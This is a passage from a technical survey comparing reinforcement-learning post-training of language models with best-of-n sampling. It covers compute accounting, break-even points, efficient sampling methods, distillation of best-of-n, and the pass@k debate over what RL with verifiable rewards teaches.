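Suppose a researcher tests both methods on 1,000 prompts and gives them the same total compute. The training compute in the example is enough for about 1,000 scored samples per prompt. For M queries, best-of-n can draw 1,000,000/M + 0.5 samples per query, where the 0.5 is the compute that the RL-trained model uses to write its own answer, measured in scored samples.

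| Queries answered | Samples per query for best-of-n at equal total compute |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 |
| 65,000 | 16 |
| 250,000 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 |

With an exchange rate of 16, best-of-n easily beats RL on the researcher's test, provided that the reward model stays accurate at large n. For a company with a million queries, RL would do far better, because the same compute budget would not cover even two base samples per query. Both comparisons use the same models and match total compute, and they differ only in how many queries the training compute is spread across.

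Published comparisons use several other denominators, each suited to a different question.

| Basis of comparison | Question it answers | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Inference compute | Which method gives better answers per unit of compute once training is over? | Best-of-16 uses 32 times as much as one RL answer |
| Training compute | Which training method makes better use of a run? | RL uses 1.6×10¹⁹ FLOP and best-of-n none |
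| Total compute over expected use | Which method needs less compute over a product's lifetime? | RL needs less after 65,000 queries |
| Dollars | Which method is cheaper for a particular developer? | The answer depends on prices, labels and salaries |
| Latency | How long does a user wait? | The two are close if 16 samples run in parallel |

Counting only inference compute suits a developer who already has the trained model. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) counts this way. It trains a small model to suggest concepts that guide a larger model's attempts at a problem. With 128 attempts per problem, the suggestions add less than 0.3% to the inference compute, so the method uses about as much as plain repeated sampling. Training the small model takes a lot of compute, because the large model has to attempt problems repeatedly to produce the reward. The paper acknowledges this but leaves training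 compute out of the comparison because training happens only once. Leaving it out is reasonable for a heavily used system but favors the trained method in a small study. WebGPT's frontier of model size against number of samples also counted only inference compute.

Training compute is mainly useful for comparing one RL run with another, and even then the total can mislead, because two runs with the same total can differ in how much the policy explored and how much it learned. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) splits the total into generating answers, updating the policy and running a reward model. The experiments trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics with GRPO at roughly fixed compute budgets. For a 3-billion-parameter policy with rule-based rewards, the best runs used about 72% of their compute on updates. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model that scored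 each step of the reasoning, the best runs used about 44% on updates, partly because the reward model took up some of the budget.

The evidence for an ideal split is weak. Wilhelm and Kao tested one model family with few repetitions, and in part of their data, a constant predicted rewards better than any curve based on the split. The best split also changed when they judged the models by accuracy instead of training reward.

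Costs measured in dollars can include expenses whose FLOP count is unknown. *ML-Agent* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter agent for machine-learning engineering that cost $322.81 to prepare. Collecting expert demonstrations from GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model, cost $214.47, supervised training $79.20 and RL $29.14. The paper divides the total by the saving per run relative to agents built on prompted models, and typically finds that the agent breaks even after a few thousand runs. The same calculation applies to best-of-n, though these baselines did not use it.

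Best-of-n compares most favorably on latency, because a developer with enough hardware can generate all n answers at once. However, the user sees nothing until the answers are finished and scored. An RL-trained model can display its first words immediately, which matters for long answers.

### Reducing the cost of best-of-n

The break-even formula counts n complete and separate answers for best-of-n, but serving software can avoid some of that work. The simplest way is to process the prompt once and share the stored result among all the samples, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes for GRPO training. With a 2,000-token prompt and 500-token answers, 16 separate samples require the model to process 40,000 tokens. Sharing the prompt reduces this to 10,000, which is four times the 2,500 needed for a single answer instead of 16 times. Best-of-n is therefore well suited to applications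 with long documents and short answers.

Abandoning weak answers before they are complete also saves compute. Sun, Haider and colleagues, in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024), start with far more answers than a GPU has the memory to finish. When memory is nearly full, the reward model scores the partial answers, and the program drops a fixed share of them, lowest scores first. The rest continue until memory fills up again. At the end, the program returns the finished answer with the highest score.

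This works when an answer's early score predicts its final one. For one prompt, Sun and colleagues generated 1,000 answers with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored each after 256 tokens and again at the end. The ideal cutoff would have stopped most answers early, kept the one with the highest final score and saved about 85.5% of the tokens. In the worked example, that saving would raise the break-even point of best-of-1,000 from about 1,000 queries to about 7,000, ignoring the extra scoring. Nobody knows the ideal cutoff in advance, so the actual method uses a fixed rejection rate and can discard the best answer.

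On AlpacaFarm prompts, speculative rejection on one GPU reached rewards that ordinary best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match. GPT-4-Turbo then compared answers from speculative rejection and from best-of-3,840 with those from best-of-120. Averaged over three models, speculative rejection won 66.2% of these comparisons and best-of-3,840 won 62.9%. Results varied widely between models, though, and with Mistral-7B best-of-3,840 won more often (76.1%, compared with 69.4% for speculative rejection).

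Three things limit what these results imply for best-of-n in practice. Speculative rejection ran on the researchers' own efficient inference code, while best-of-n used a standard library function, so some of the speedup may come from the software. The gains were also smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already gone through alignment training and tended to write shorter answers, leaving fewer chances to reject them. Finally, a single H100 GPU could hold 120 complete answers at once, so developers who need only 16 are unlikely to run out of memory.

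Blockwise selection chooses among short pieces of text instead of whole answers. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023), the base policy generates K continuations of M tokens each. A second model, the prefix scorer, predicts the final reward of each continuation, and the program keeps the best one and repeats from there. For a given K, this method generates about as much text as best-of-K, but it reached the same reward with a K up to ten times smaller. It can also show the user each block right after choosing it.

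The advantage comes from repeating the selection. With K = 4 and ten blocks, the model writes only as much text as four full answers. Mudgal and colleagues give an upper bound on the KL divergence from the base policy, equal to the number of blocks times (log K − (K−1)/K), which is 6.4 nats here. Ordinary best-of-n would need about 1,600 answers to move that far. The actual divergence may be smaller, though, and moving further from the base policy helps only if the prefix scorer scores good openings higher than bad ones.

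Training the prefix scorer takes a fixed amount of compute that ordinary best-of-n does not need. One way to train it is to sample answers from the base policy, score them and teach the prefix scorer to predict each score from the beginning of the answer. If all the models are the same size, sampling and scoring take 2 FLOP per parameter per token each and training takes 6, for a total of 10, half as much as PPO. Mudgal and colleagues also got good results when they used a prefix scorer with a different base model without retraining the scorer, so a developer could train one scorer and use it with several models.

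A developer can also avoid the extra sampling compute on each query by training the model to imitate its own selected answers, but this requires another training run.

### How much RL compute replaces extra inference

So far the RL run has had a fixed size, but a developer can also enlarge it and must then decide whether extra compute helps more in training or at inference. In the October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Toby Ord estimated that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes 10,000 times more RL compute. This estimate is for reasoning models, which RL has trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The extra inference compute goes mainly into longer reasoning, not more samples.

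Ord read the figure off two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, against compute on a logarithmic scale. Using 100 times more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, a slope that Ord describes as almost exactly half as steep. If accuracy rises by a points with every tenfold increase in inference compute and by b points with every tenfold increase in RL compute, then matching an I-fold increase in inference takes

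I^(a/b) times as much RL compute.

With a/b = 2 and I = 100, this gives 10,000. The result is very sensitive to the slopes because their ratio is an exponent. Ord's rounded readings, a = 30 and b = 16.5, give about 4,300.

Ord checked the estimate against later models. A chart from the launch of o3, o1's successor, shows accuracy on another version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold, close to the predicted slope. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens for the same performance. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3 on two other tests. The GPT-5 comparison is weaker evidence, because Ord inferred from the pattern itself that GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3, and the models may differ in other ways.

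In its February 2026 reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, the research group Epoch AI agreed that when a model can already solve a task by using more inference compute, increasing inference is often more efficient than adding RL. It advised treating the 10,000-fold figure with caution because Ord had estimated the slopes from a few points on charts without numbers on the compute axis. The small number of points is the larger problem, because Ord's November 2025 preprint, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, had included a version of the charts with relative compute marked on the axis, which confirmed the 100-fold range but added no data points.

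Epoch AI's more serious objection is that better algorithms can change the slope. It cites a study in which an improved RL method gained accuracy more than twice as fast as GRPO, although the study used far less compute than OpenAI did. If b doubled, a/b would fall to 1, and 100 times more RL would match 100 times more inference. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient at first, because it was a small part of the cost of training. The 10,000-fold figure is therefore better read as a rough description of OpenAI's early reasoning models than as a general law.

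Even with Ord's slopes, more RL can be worthwhile, because a developer does the training only once. In Ord's example, tenfold more RL raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of pretraining and cuts the inference compute needed for the same result to a third. For a widely used model, this saves much more compute than it adds. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. It then saves compute overall only if inference would otherwise use more than 6.75 times the total training compute before the increase.

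Neither side compared an RL-trained model with best-of-n from its base policy, so the 10,000-fold figure can't be used to convert between RL training compute and best-of-n samples. RL also helps make extra inference useful. In one of Ord's examples, a reasoning model from Anthropic made productive use of about 30 times as many tokens as its probable base model. Ord concluded that most of the improvement required those longer answers. Epoch AI adds that RL has enabled models to do some tasks that earlier models could not do with any amount of inference compute. It also notes that Ord's estimates mostly leave out best-of-n, so the returns to inference could be higher than he estimated.

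Longer answers would greatly change the worked example, but counting samples alone would not show this. If RL makes answers 30 times longer, one RL answer takes 2.4×10¹⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as best-of-16 with short answers. If the training rollouts are also 30 times longer, training takes 4.8×10²⁰ FLOP and the break-even point rises from 65,000 to 30 million queries.

The two sides also disagree about how long high inference costs will last. Ord emphasizes that a company pays them again with every use. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by very roughly five to ten times a year, through smaller models, shorter reasoning and better hardware. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% accuracy on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same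 accuracy, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on these tests.

As inference gets cheaper, an RL run needs more queries to recover its cost in dollars. If inference became five times cheaper right after a training run, the 65,000 queries in the example would become about 320,000. When the saving comes from a new base model, the developer may also have to repeat the RL run, so the number of queries available to recover the cost of each run depends on how soon a better model replaces the current one.

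## Training on selected answers, and training a model to be sampled many times

Best-of-n generates many answers to every query, but a model trained to imitate its own selected answers needs to write only one. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes fine-tuning in general as doing the inference computation during training instead of for every input. An RL-trained model also writes one answer per query, so developers can compare RL with training on selected answers by training compute alone if the answers are equally long.

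### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

In each round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the current model writes several answers to each prompt and then trains on the best of them. If an automatic checker scores the answers, the training program can keep every answer that passes instead of only one. Training minimizes

−Σ log π(y|x)

over the kept pairs of prompt x and answer y, and the updated model writes the answers for the next round.

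In 2023, Dong and colleagues named this procedure RAFT, for reward-ranked fine-tuning. Meta used it the same year for its Llama 2 chat models, which it also trained with PPO. STaR (2022), a similar earlier method, generates only one answer per problem, can put the correct answer in the prompt when a problem is hard, and restarts training from the original pretrained model in every round.

*BRiTE* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, relates the method to expectation–maximization, a statistical procedure for data with a hidden part. Here the hidden part is the reasoning that leads to a correct answer. Sampling and filtering produce examples of this reasoning, and the training step makes the model more likely to generate them. If the model imitated the examples perfectly, one round would make it right on every training prompt it could ever solve. In practice, each round achieves only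 part of that improvement, so developers usually run many rounds.

Under the earlier rule, a forward pass takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token and training takes 6. If the reward model is as large as the policy, sampling and scoring K answers takes 4K, and training on the one kept answer adds 6. At K = 10 the total is 46 per prompt, a little more than two PPO rollouts at 20 each. The compute for the earlier example PPO run of 200,000 rollouts would therefore cover about 87,000 prompts of rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

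With a checker in place of the reward model, imitation uses less compute than RL for the same number of samples. Suppose the model writes four answers and two are right. Sampling all four takes 8 units of compute and training on the two right ones takes 12, for a total of 20. An RL method that trains on all four uses 32.

### What wrong answers add

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, changes the weights in the direction

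r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x),

averaged over the sampled answers. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in weights that raises log π(y|x) fastest. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the wrong ones drop out and the update is the same as imitating the right ones. If wrong answers score −1, the update also makes them less probable. Lambert likewise notes that RLHF, unlike instruction tuning, shows a model which answers to avoid.

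Scoring answers +1 or −1 is the same as doubling the 1-or-0 score and subtracting 1. Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the average update unchanged, because probabilities sum to 1 and so the average of ∇ log π over the model's own answers is zero. With unlimited samples and a single update per batch, the two methods would therefore move the model in the same direction and differ only in step size.

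Real batches contain only a few answers per prompt, so it matters whether training imitates right answers or penalizes wrong ones. Suppose a model gives a right answer A 30% of the time, another right answer B 20% and a wrong answer C 50%. Each probability comes from an underlying score called a logit. Imitating a sampled A raises A's logit by 0.7 units, lowers B's by 0.2 and lowers C's by 0.5. Penalizing a sampled C lowers C's logit by 0.5 and raises A's by 0.3 and B's by 0.2. Imitation thus favors whichever right answer was sampled at the expense of the other, while the penalty helps both.

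### Imitation against RL on mathematics

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared rejection-sampling fine-tuning with several RL methods in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems. Each iteration used 1,024 problems, with four answers per problem for both RAFT and GRPO, and a program checked the final answers. The table gives single-answer accuracy in percent, averaged over three mathematics tests.

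| Method | Qwen 7B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Plain RAFT achieved 88% of GRPO's gain on the Qwen model and 84% on the Llama model. RAFT++ achieved 99% and 95%. It still trains only on correct answers but adds two techniques from PPO. It reweights each token by how much the token's probability has changed since the model generated it, and it limits how far that weight can move. Reweighting without the limit did worse than plain RAFT.

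RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, slowed at around iteration 100, and later fell behind. Its entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are, also dropped much faster. Xiong and colleagues think the model stopped finding new ways to solve problems. In a follow-up test on the Llama model, they loosened the upper limit on the token weights, which kept the entropy more stable and improved RAFT++ late in training. This result supports their explanation and fits the example above, in which imitation favors one right answer over another.

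Learning from wrong answers can also do harm. When all four answers to a problem are wrong, REINFORCE makes them all less probable without indicating what would be better. Removing these problems improved REINFORCE considerably on the Llama model, while removing problems with four right answers did little. GRPO effectively excludes both kinds of problem, because every answer's reward equals the group average and its advantage is therefore zero. Xiong and colleagues conclude that excluding these problems accounts for most of GRPO's lead over REINFORCE. Their explanation may be incomplete, because subtracting the group average from the rewards in REINFORCE also excludes them, yet the version with only this change did not earn a higher reward.

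The experiment matches training compute fairly closely, since RAFT and GRPO drew the same number of answers per iteration and RAFT needs fewer updates. It measures only single-answer accuracy, at a temperature of 1.0. A lower temperature might have raised the 23.6% and 13.1% without any training.

Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* that imitation falls further behind RL as answers get longer. In their theory, one learner receives n correct solutions to copy, while another receives n of the base policy's own solutions with scores. A solution scores higher the earlier it reaches the right answer within a budget of H tokens. Up to constants and logarithms, any method that only copies can lose H/√n in the worst case, while a simple RL method loses at most about H/n. With H and n both at 10,000, these losses are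 100 and 1.

The gap arises because a learner that copies correct solutions gets no information about which ones are quick. The proof requires a base policy whose solutions vary widely in score and are reasonably often better than average. Setlur and colleagues found both properties in common models. The theory treats one round of keeping correct samples as copying, so the result applies less directly to RAFT, which scores fresh answers in every round. A developer could also score shorter solutions higher before choosing which to keep.

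### Training a model to match best-of-n

Training a model π on the highest-scoring of n answers has an exact target, the best-of-n distribution πₙ. Minimizing the average of −log π(y) over answers drawn from πₙ is the same as minimizing KL(πₙ‖π), which is zero only when π equals πₙ. In practice, this works poorly with limited data. Gui and colleagues saw only a marginal improvement over the base policy, and Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, could not get a good balance of reward and KL.

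BoNBoN, the method of Gui and colleagues, also uses the worst answer in each batch. Its loss is

α · [−log π(w)] + (1−α) · [log(π(w)/π(l)) − log(π₀(w)/π₀(l)) − gₙ]²,

averaged over prompts, where w is the best of the n answers, l the worst and π₀ the base policy. The first term is ordinary imitation. The second sets a target for how much the odds of w against l should rise. The target follows from the formula for best-of-n, in which an answer's probability grows by the factor n·F^(n−1), with F its reward quantile. Taking the logarithm and averaging over the best and worst of n draws gives

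gₙ = (n−1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)).

For n = 8, the target is 18.1 nats. Because n fixes the target, developers do not have to tune a penalty weight. Training on the second term alone can fail, since a model can widen the gap by making both w and l less probable, as long as l falls further. When Gui and colleagues trained on that term alone, probability shifted toward very long answers. The imitation term prevents this by keeping w probable.

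Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN with a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogue and summarization, drawing eight answers per prompt. Models trained with DPO, or with a related method called IPO, could reach similar win rates, but some nearly doubled the average length of the answers. BoNBoN changed the length much less. The baselines did not include online RL, in which the model keeps generating new answers during training. They suggest that the known advantage of online methods may be artificial, but they leave testing this to others.

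Variational best-of-n, the method of Amini and colleagues, reverses the KL divergence and minimizes KL(π‖πₙ). When scores vary continuously, this is equivalent to maximizing

(n−1) · E[log F(y)] − KL(π‖π₀),

where E is the average over the trained model's own answers. This is KL-penalized RL with log F as the reward and a penalty weight of 1/(n−1), so Amini and colleagues could optimize it with PPO.

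The new reward depends only on how answers rank, so a few extreme scores cannot dominate training. It also penalizes bad answers heavily. An answer at the 1st percentile scores −4.6, one at the 10th −2.3, the median −0.7 and the best possible answer 0. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 10th raises the reward more than three times as much as moving from the median to the top.

To estimate F, the researchers sample M answers from the base policy in advance and count how many score lower than the given answer. The number n then only sets the strength of optimization, so raising it requires no extra samples. But errors in F matter more as n grows. At n = 100, estimating a quantile as 0.995 when it is 1 reduces the answer's weight by about 40%.

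One experiment trained GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews, with many settings for each method. The researchers then identified the Pareto front, the models for which no other trained model had both a better score and a lower KL. Variational best-of-n produced half of these models, whether the score was win rate or average reward. On win rate, DPO produced 42% and PPO 4%. On average reward, DPO produced 10% and PPO 33%. Actual best-of-n sampling was better than all the trained models. PPO used a software library's default settings, so careful tuning might have improved its results.

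In a second experiment, on Reddit summaries, a larger reward model scored the results. Variational best-of-n clearly beat PPO at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, and the two were about equal at 0.75 and 1. However, the two methods did not have equal training compute. The main PPO runs take about the same time with either reward, but variational best-of-n also needs compute to estimate F. The summarization experiment used 200 base answers per prompt for that estimate, and 10,000 training episodes. If each episode had a new prompt, sampling and scoring those answers would take about 40 times as much compute as the PPO episodes. Developers can reuse the estimates in later runs, and 32 answers per prompt already worked well in the movie-review experiment.

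### Combining both directions of KL

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, minimize a weighted sum of the two divergences:

(1−b) · KL(πₙ‖π) + b · KL(π‖πₙ).

The first divergence is large when the model rarely gives answers that best-of-n would give, so minimizing it keeps the outputs varied. The second is large when the model gives answers that best-of-n would rarely give. Minimizing it concentrates the model on good answers, but sometimes on too few of them. In a summarization test with n = 8, weighting the two equally reduced both divergences and raised the reward quantile about as much as minimizing the second alone.

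The practical version, J-BOND, repeatedly trains the model to imitate best-of-2 sampling from a slowly moving copy of itself, which Sessa and colleagues call the anchor. Selection compounds over rounds, so nobody has to choose a large n in advance. For each prompt, J-BOND samples two answers from the anchor and one from the current model. It trains the model to imitate the better anchor answer, and applies a penalty of log 16 if the model's own answer scores below both anchor answers. A median answer scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is log 2, which equals −log F at the median. The anchor's weights then move a small step toward the model's.

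On Google's Gemma 7B, J-BOND reached a higher reward at the same KL than REINFORCE did with any of four penalty weights. REINFORCE drew two answers per prompt. If all models are the same size, the 2-and-6 rule gives about 26 FLOP per parameter per token for each prompt with J-BOND and 24 with REINFORCE, so the two methods used nearly the same training compute. Google used J-BOND to train several of its open models, including Gemma 1.1.

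No policy can beat the exponential tilt on average reward at equal KL, so J-BOND's lead comes from imperfect RL training rather than a better target. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that rank-based rewards are harder to exploit, but they compared J-BOND with REINFORCE only on the reward that both methods were optimizing.

### Training a model to be sampled many times

A developer who plans to draw n answers for every query can train the model for that use. Nakano and colleagues proposed this in 2021. In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024), Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues maximize the expected reward of the answer that best-of-n selects from samples of the model being trained. Under this objective, a weak answer doesn't lower the reward if another answer in the batch is good, so the model can try different approaches.

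With a perfect selector, the objective becomes the probability that at least one of n answers is right, which is 1 − pⁿ if a single answer fails with probability p. A small increase in the single-answer success rate raises this probability by n·p^(n−1) times as much. For n = 32, this factor is 23 for a problem the model solves 1% of the time, 1.2 for one it solves 10% of the time, and nearly zero for one it solves half the time. Ordinary RL gives the same weight to an increase in the single-answer success rate on each of these problems.

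Chow and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on MATH, a set of competition problems. They measured pass@n, the share of problems for which at least one of n answers is right. Training for pass@n raised pass@32 from 60.0% to 67.0%, while standard RL lowered it slightly. On HumanEval, a programming test, their method raised pass@16 from 61.6% to 67.1%, while standard RL lowered it to 59.8%.

Results with a learned selector were much lower. Gemma 2B answered about 22% of the MATH problems correctly with one sample and 26.8% with best-of-32, so the selector captured only about an eighth of the gain a perfect one would have given. Chow and colleagues therefore also trained a version in which the learned selector picks the answer and the reward depends on whether that answer is right. This teaches the model to write answers that the selector judges correctly. It raised best-of-32 accuracy to 30.8% and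 single-answer accuracy to 26%. Training with a different selector from the one used at test time helped much less.

In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to rewards between 0 and 1, such as the share of tests that a program passes. Their objective, max@k, is the expected highest reward among k answers, which equals pass@k when every reward is 0 or 1. They sample n answers, with n at least k, and form every possible group of k. To calculate an answer's new reward, they add up the highest original reward from each group that contains it and divide by the total number of groups.

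The earlier answers A to D, with scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, form six groups of two. A belongs to three of them and has the highest score in each, so its new reward is 3 × 0.7/6, or 0.35. C gets 0.283, and B and D get 0.25 each. Subtracting the average reward of 0.283 leaves A at 0.067, C at zero, and B and D at −0.033. Ordinary RL would have rewarded C as well as A, since C's score is above the average score of 0.425. With groups of three, B, C and D all receive the same reward, and A receives a higher one.

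GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of samples, so the later updates use samples from an earlier version of the model. Bagirov and colleagues add an approximate correction for this. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 2,490 programming tasks, with eight answers per task, and tested it with up to 128 answers per task. Their method beat the starting model at max@128 on all five test sets, with gains from 0.008 to 0.091. A competing method designed for the same purpose scored below the starting model on all five, so optimizing for many samples does not guarantee gains.

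### Reporting all four cells

Bagirov and colleagues also trained the Qwen model with ordinary GRPO, using the share of tests passed as the reward. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. Training improved the model's results with one sample but worsened them with 128, because its entropy had moved toward zero and repeated samples were more alike.

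Both changes can happen together. Suppose a base policy solves half of the problems 50% of the time and the other half 2% of the time, and RL raises the 50% to 80% but lowers the 2% to 0.5%. Accuracy with one sample rises from 26% to 40%, while pass@128 falls from 96% to 74% because the hard problems now often need more than 128 samples.

A fair test therefore needs four results, one each for the base policy and the trained model with one sample and with n samples. The table gives these results in percent for three experiments. The CodeContests and LiveCodeBench rows show GRPO runs by Bagirov and colleagues, with a perfect selector and n = 128. The MATH row shows the version that Chow and colleagues trained with a learned selector, with n = 32.

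| Test | Base policy, one sample | Base policy, n samples | Trained model, one sample | Trained model, n samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 21.1 | 54.1 | 25.7 | 51.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 21.1 | 51.0 | 26.8 | 49.3 |
| MATH | 22 | 26.8 | 26 | 30.8 |

Leaving out some combinations of model and sample count can be badly misleading. On CodeContests, the trained model with 128 samples scores 30.5 points higher than the base policy with one, but the base policy gains 33 points from 128 samples without any training. Comparing the two models with only one sample each would show a 4.6-point gain from RL and miss the loss at 128 samples. That loss is only about seven of the 276 test problems, so the safer conclusion is that RL brought no benefit at 128 samples.

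On MATH, training alone adds 4 points, selection alone adds 4.8 and the two together add 8.8, so the gains are almost exactly additive. One answer from the trained model is nearly as accurate as best-of-32 from the base policy. A developer could use the training to save most of the inference compute, or keep drawing 32 answers for higher accuracy. In WebGPT, by contrast, RL added little once the models with and without it both used selection.

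All four cells need the same test problems, and the two cells with n samples need the same selector. Temperature should be tuned separately for each cell, because a single temperature for the whole table could favor either model. Chow and colleagues found that the best temperature for pass@n rises with n, because a perfect selector benefits from variety. With their learned selector, lower temperatures usually worked better, and at high temperatures accuracy fell as n grew, probably because the selector picked more bad answers.

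## RL with checkable rewards against repeated sampling from the base model

In the coding experiments by Bagirov and colleagues, ordinary GRPO improved performance with one sample but reduced it with 128. Since 2025, researchers have debated how general this pattern is, and whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve.

Most of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. To estimate it, researchers draw n samples per problem, with n at least k, and count the correct ones, c. The estimate is

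pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k),

averaged over problems, because the fraction is the chance that a random group of k samples contains no correct one. With 2 correct answers among 10 samples, pass@3 is 53%.

Best-of-k matches pass@k only with a perfect selector. For software, a thorough set of tests comes close to one, but someone who asks a mathematics question usually can't check the answer. With an imperfect selector, best-of-k accuracy can be far below pass@k, as Chow and colleagues found with their learned selector on MATH. Pass@k is therefore an upper bound on the accuracy users would get from k samples of the base model.

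### Base models catch up at large k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics models included Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and they sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem. The RL-trained models were ahead with few samples, but the base models caught up and then passed them with tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points with 128 samples per problem.

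The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B with six RL algorithms on 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems from Omni-MATH. They tested the trained models on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, an easier set. The table gives pass@k in percent for some of these runs.

| Model | Omni-MATH, k = 1 | Omni-MATH, k = 256 | MATH500, k = 1 | MATH500, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
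| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 97.2 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 96.4 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

RL more than doubled the base model's accuracy with one sample, but nearly all of that advantage was gone at 256 samples, where most of the RL runs tied with the base model. Three of the six algorithms scored slightly higher than it on Omni-MATH, and all six did on MATH500. GRPO fell clearly behind the base model with more training. Between steps 150 and 450, its accuracy on Omni-MATH rose about three points with one sample but fell more than four with 256.

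Yue and colleagues go further, concluding that the base model can already produce every line of reasoning the RL-trained model uses. The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, and the RL-trained model solved 19 of those 23 and none of the others. In one range of programming problems, the base model solved four that the RL-trained model missed, and missed one that the RL-trained model solved. The researchers also found that the RL-trained model's answers were among those the base model was likely to give, but they measured these probabilities for only two problems.

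Less varied output explains part of the loss at large k. When the researchers raised the RL-trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, its pass@k rose slightly but stayed below the base model's. By contrast, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on solutions written by that stronger model, had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k tested.

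### Longer training and faulty reasoning

These findings may reflect RL runs that were too short or too narrow. *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied much longer training. It found that the trained model solved tasks that the base model missed even with many samples, according to *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Liu and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had used a single subject and stopped before the model had explored much. Longer training doesn't always help, though, since tripling it lowered pass@256 in the GRPO run by Yue and colleagues.

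Another reply is that a base model can reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted a sample as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning were right. It compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version that other researchers had trained on 17,000 mathematics problems. An 8-billion-parameter language model checked each piece of reasoning several times.

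The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k, but when the reasoning also had to be correct, the RL-trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, whose problems the base model could not have memorized because they appeared after its training data ended. The advantage was smaller on MATH500, where the base model can reason correctly to most answers given enough attempts. The RL-trained model had no advantage on Minerva, perhaps because its RL training had covered only math problems with whole-number answers.

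Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 20% of the time, sound reasoning earns more than the average reward, so GRPO makes it more probable.

This evidence depends on an automatic checker, although the researchers did inspect cases where the two measures disagreed. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this issue and read solutions by hand for AIME 2024 problems that the models rarely solved, after removing those that were easy to guess. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge clearly, and the RL-trained model for four of six. These models were smaller than the ones Wen and colleagues used, and six problems are too few to decide between the two accounts.

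Programming is a better test because a program that passes all its tests is rarely a lucky guess. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B, an RL-trained model, beat its starting model on most of six versions of LiveCodeBench, with up to 1,024 samples. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite on LiveCodeBench with two other models. The effect of RLVR on pass@k therefore depends on the starting model and the training recipe.

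### Converting RL samples into base samples

Pass@k curves can also show how many base samples match a given number of RL samples. Sun and colleagues proposed the rule

N_base ≈ α · N_RL^β,

where α depends mainly on the model and β on the type of task. They fitted β at 0.6 for MATH500, 1 for the science questions of GPQA and the instructions of IFEval, and 0 for AIME.

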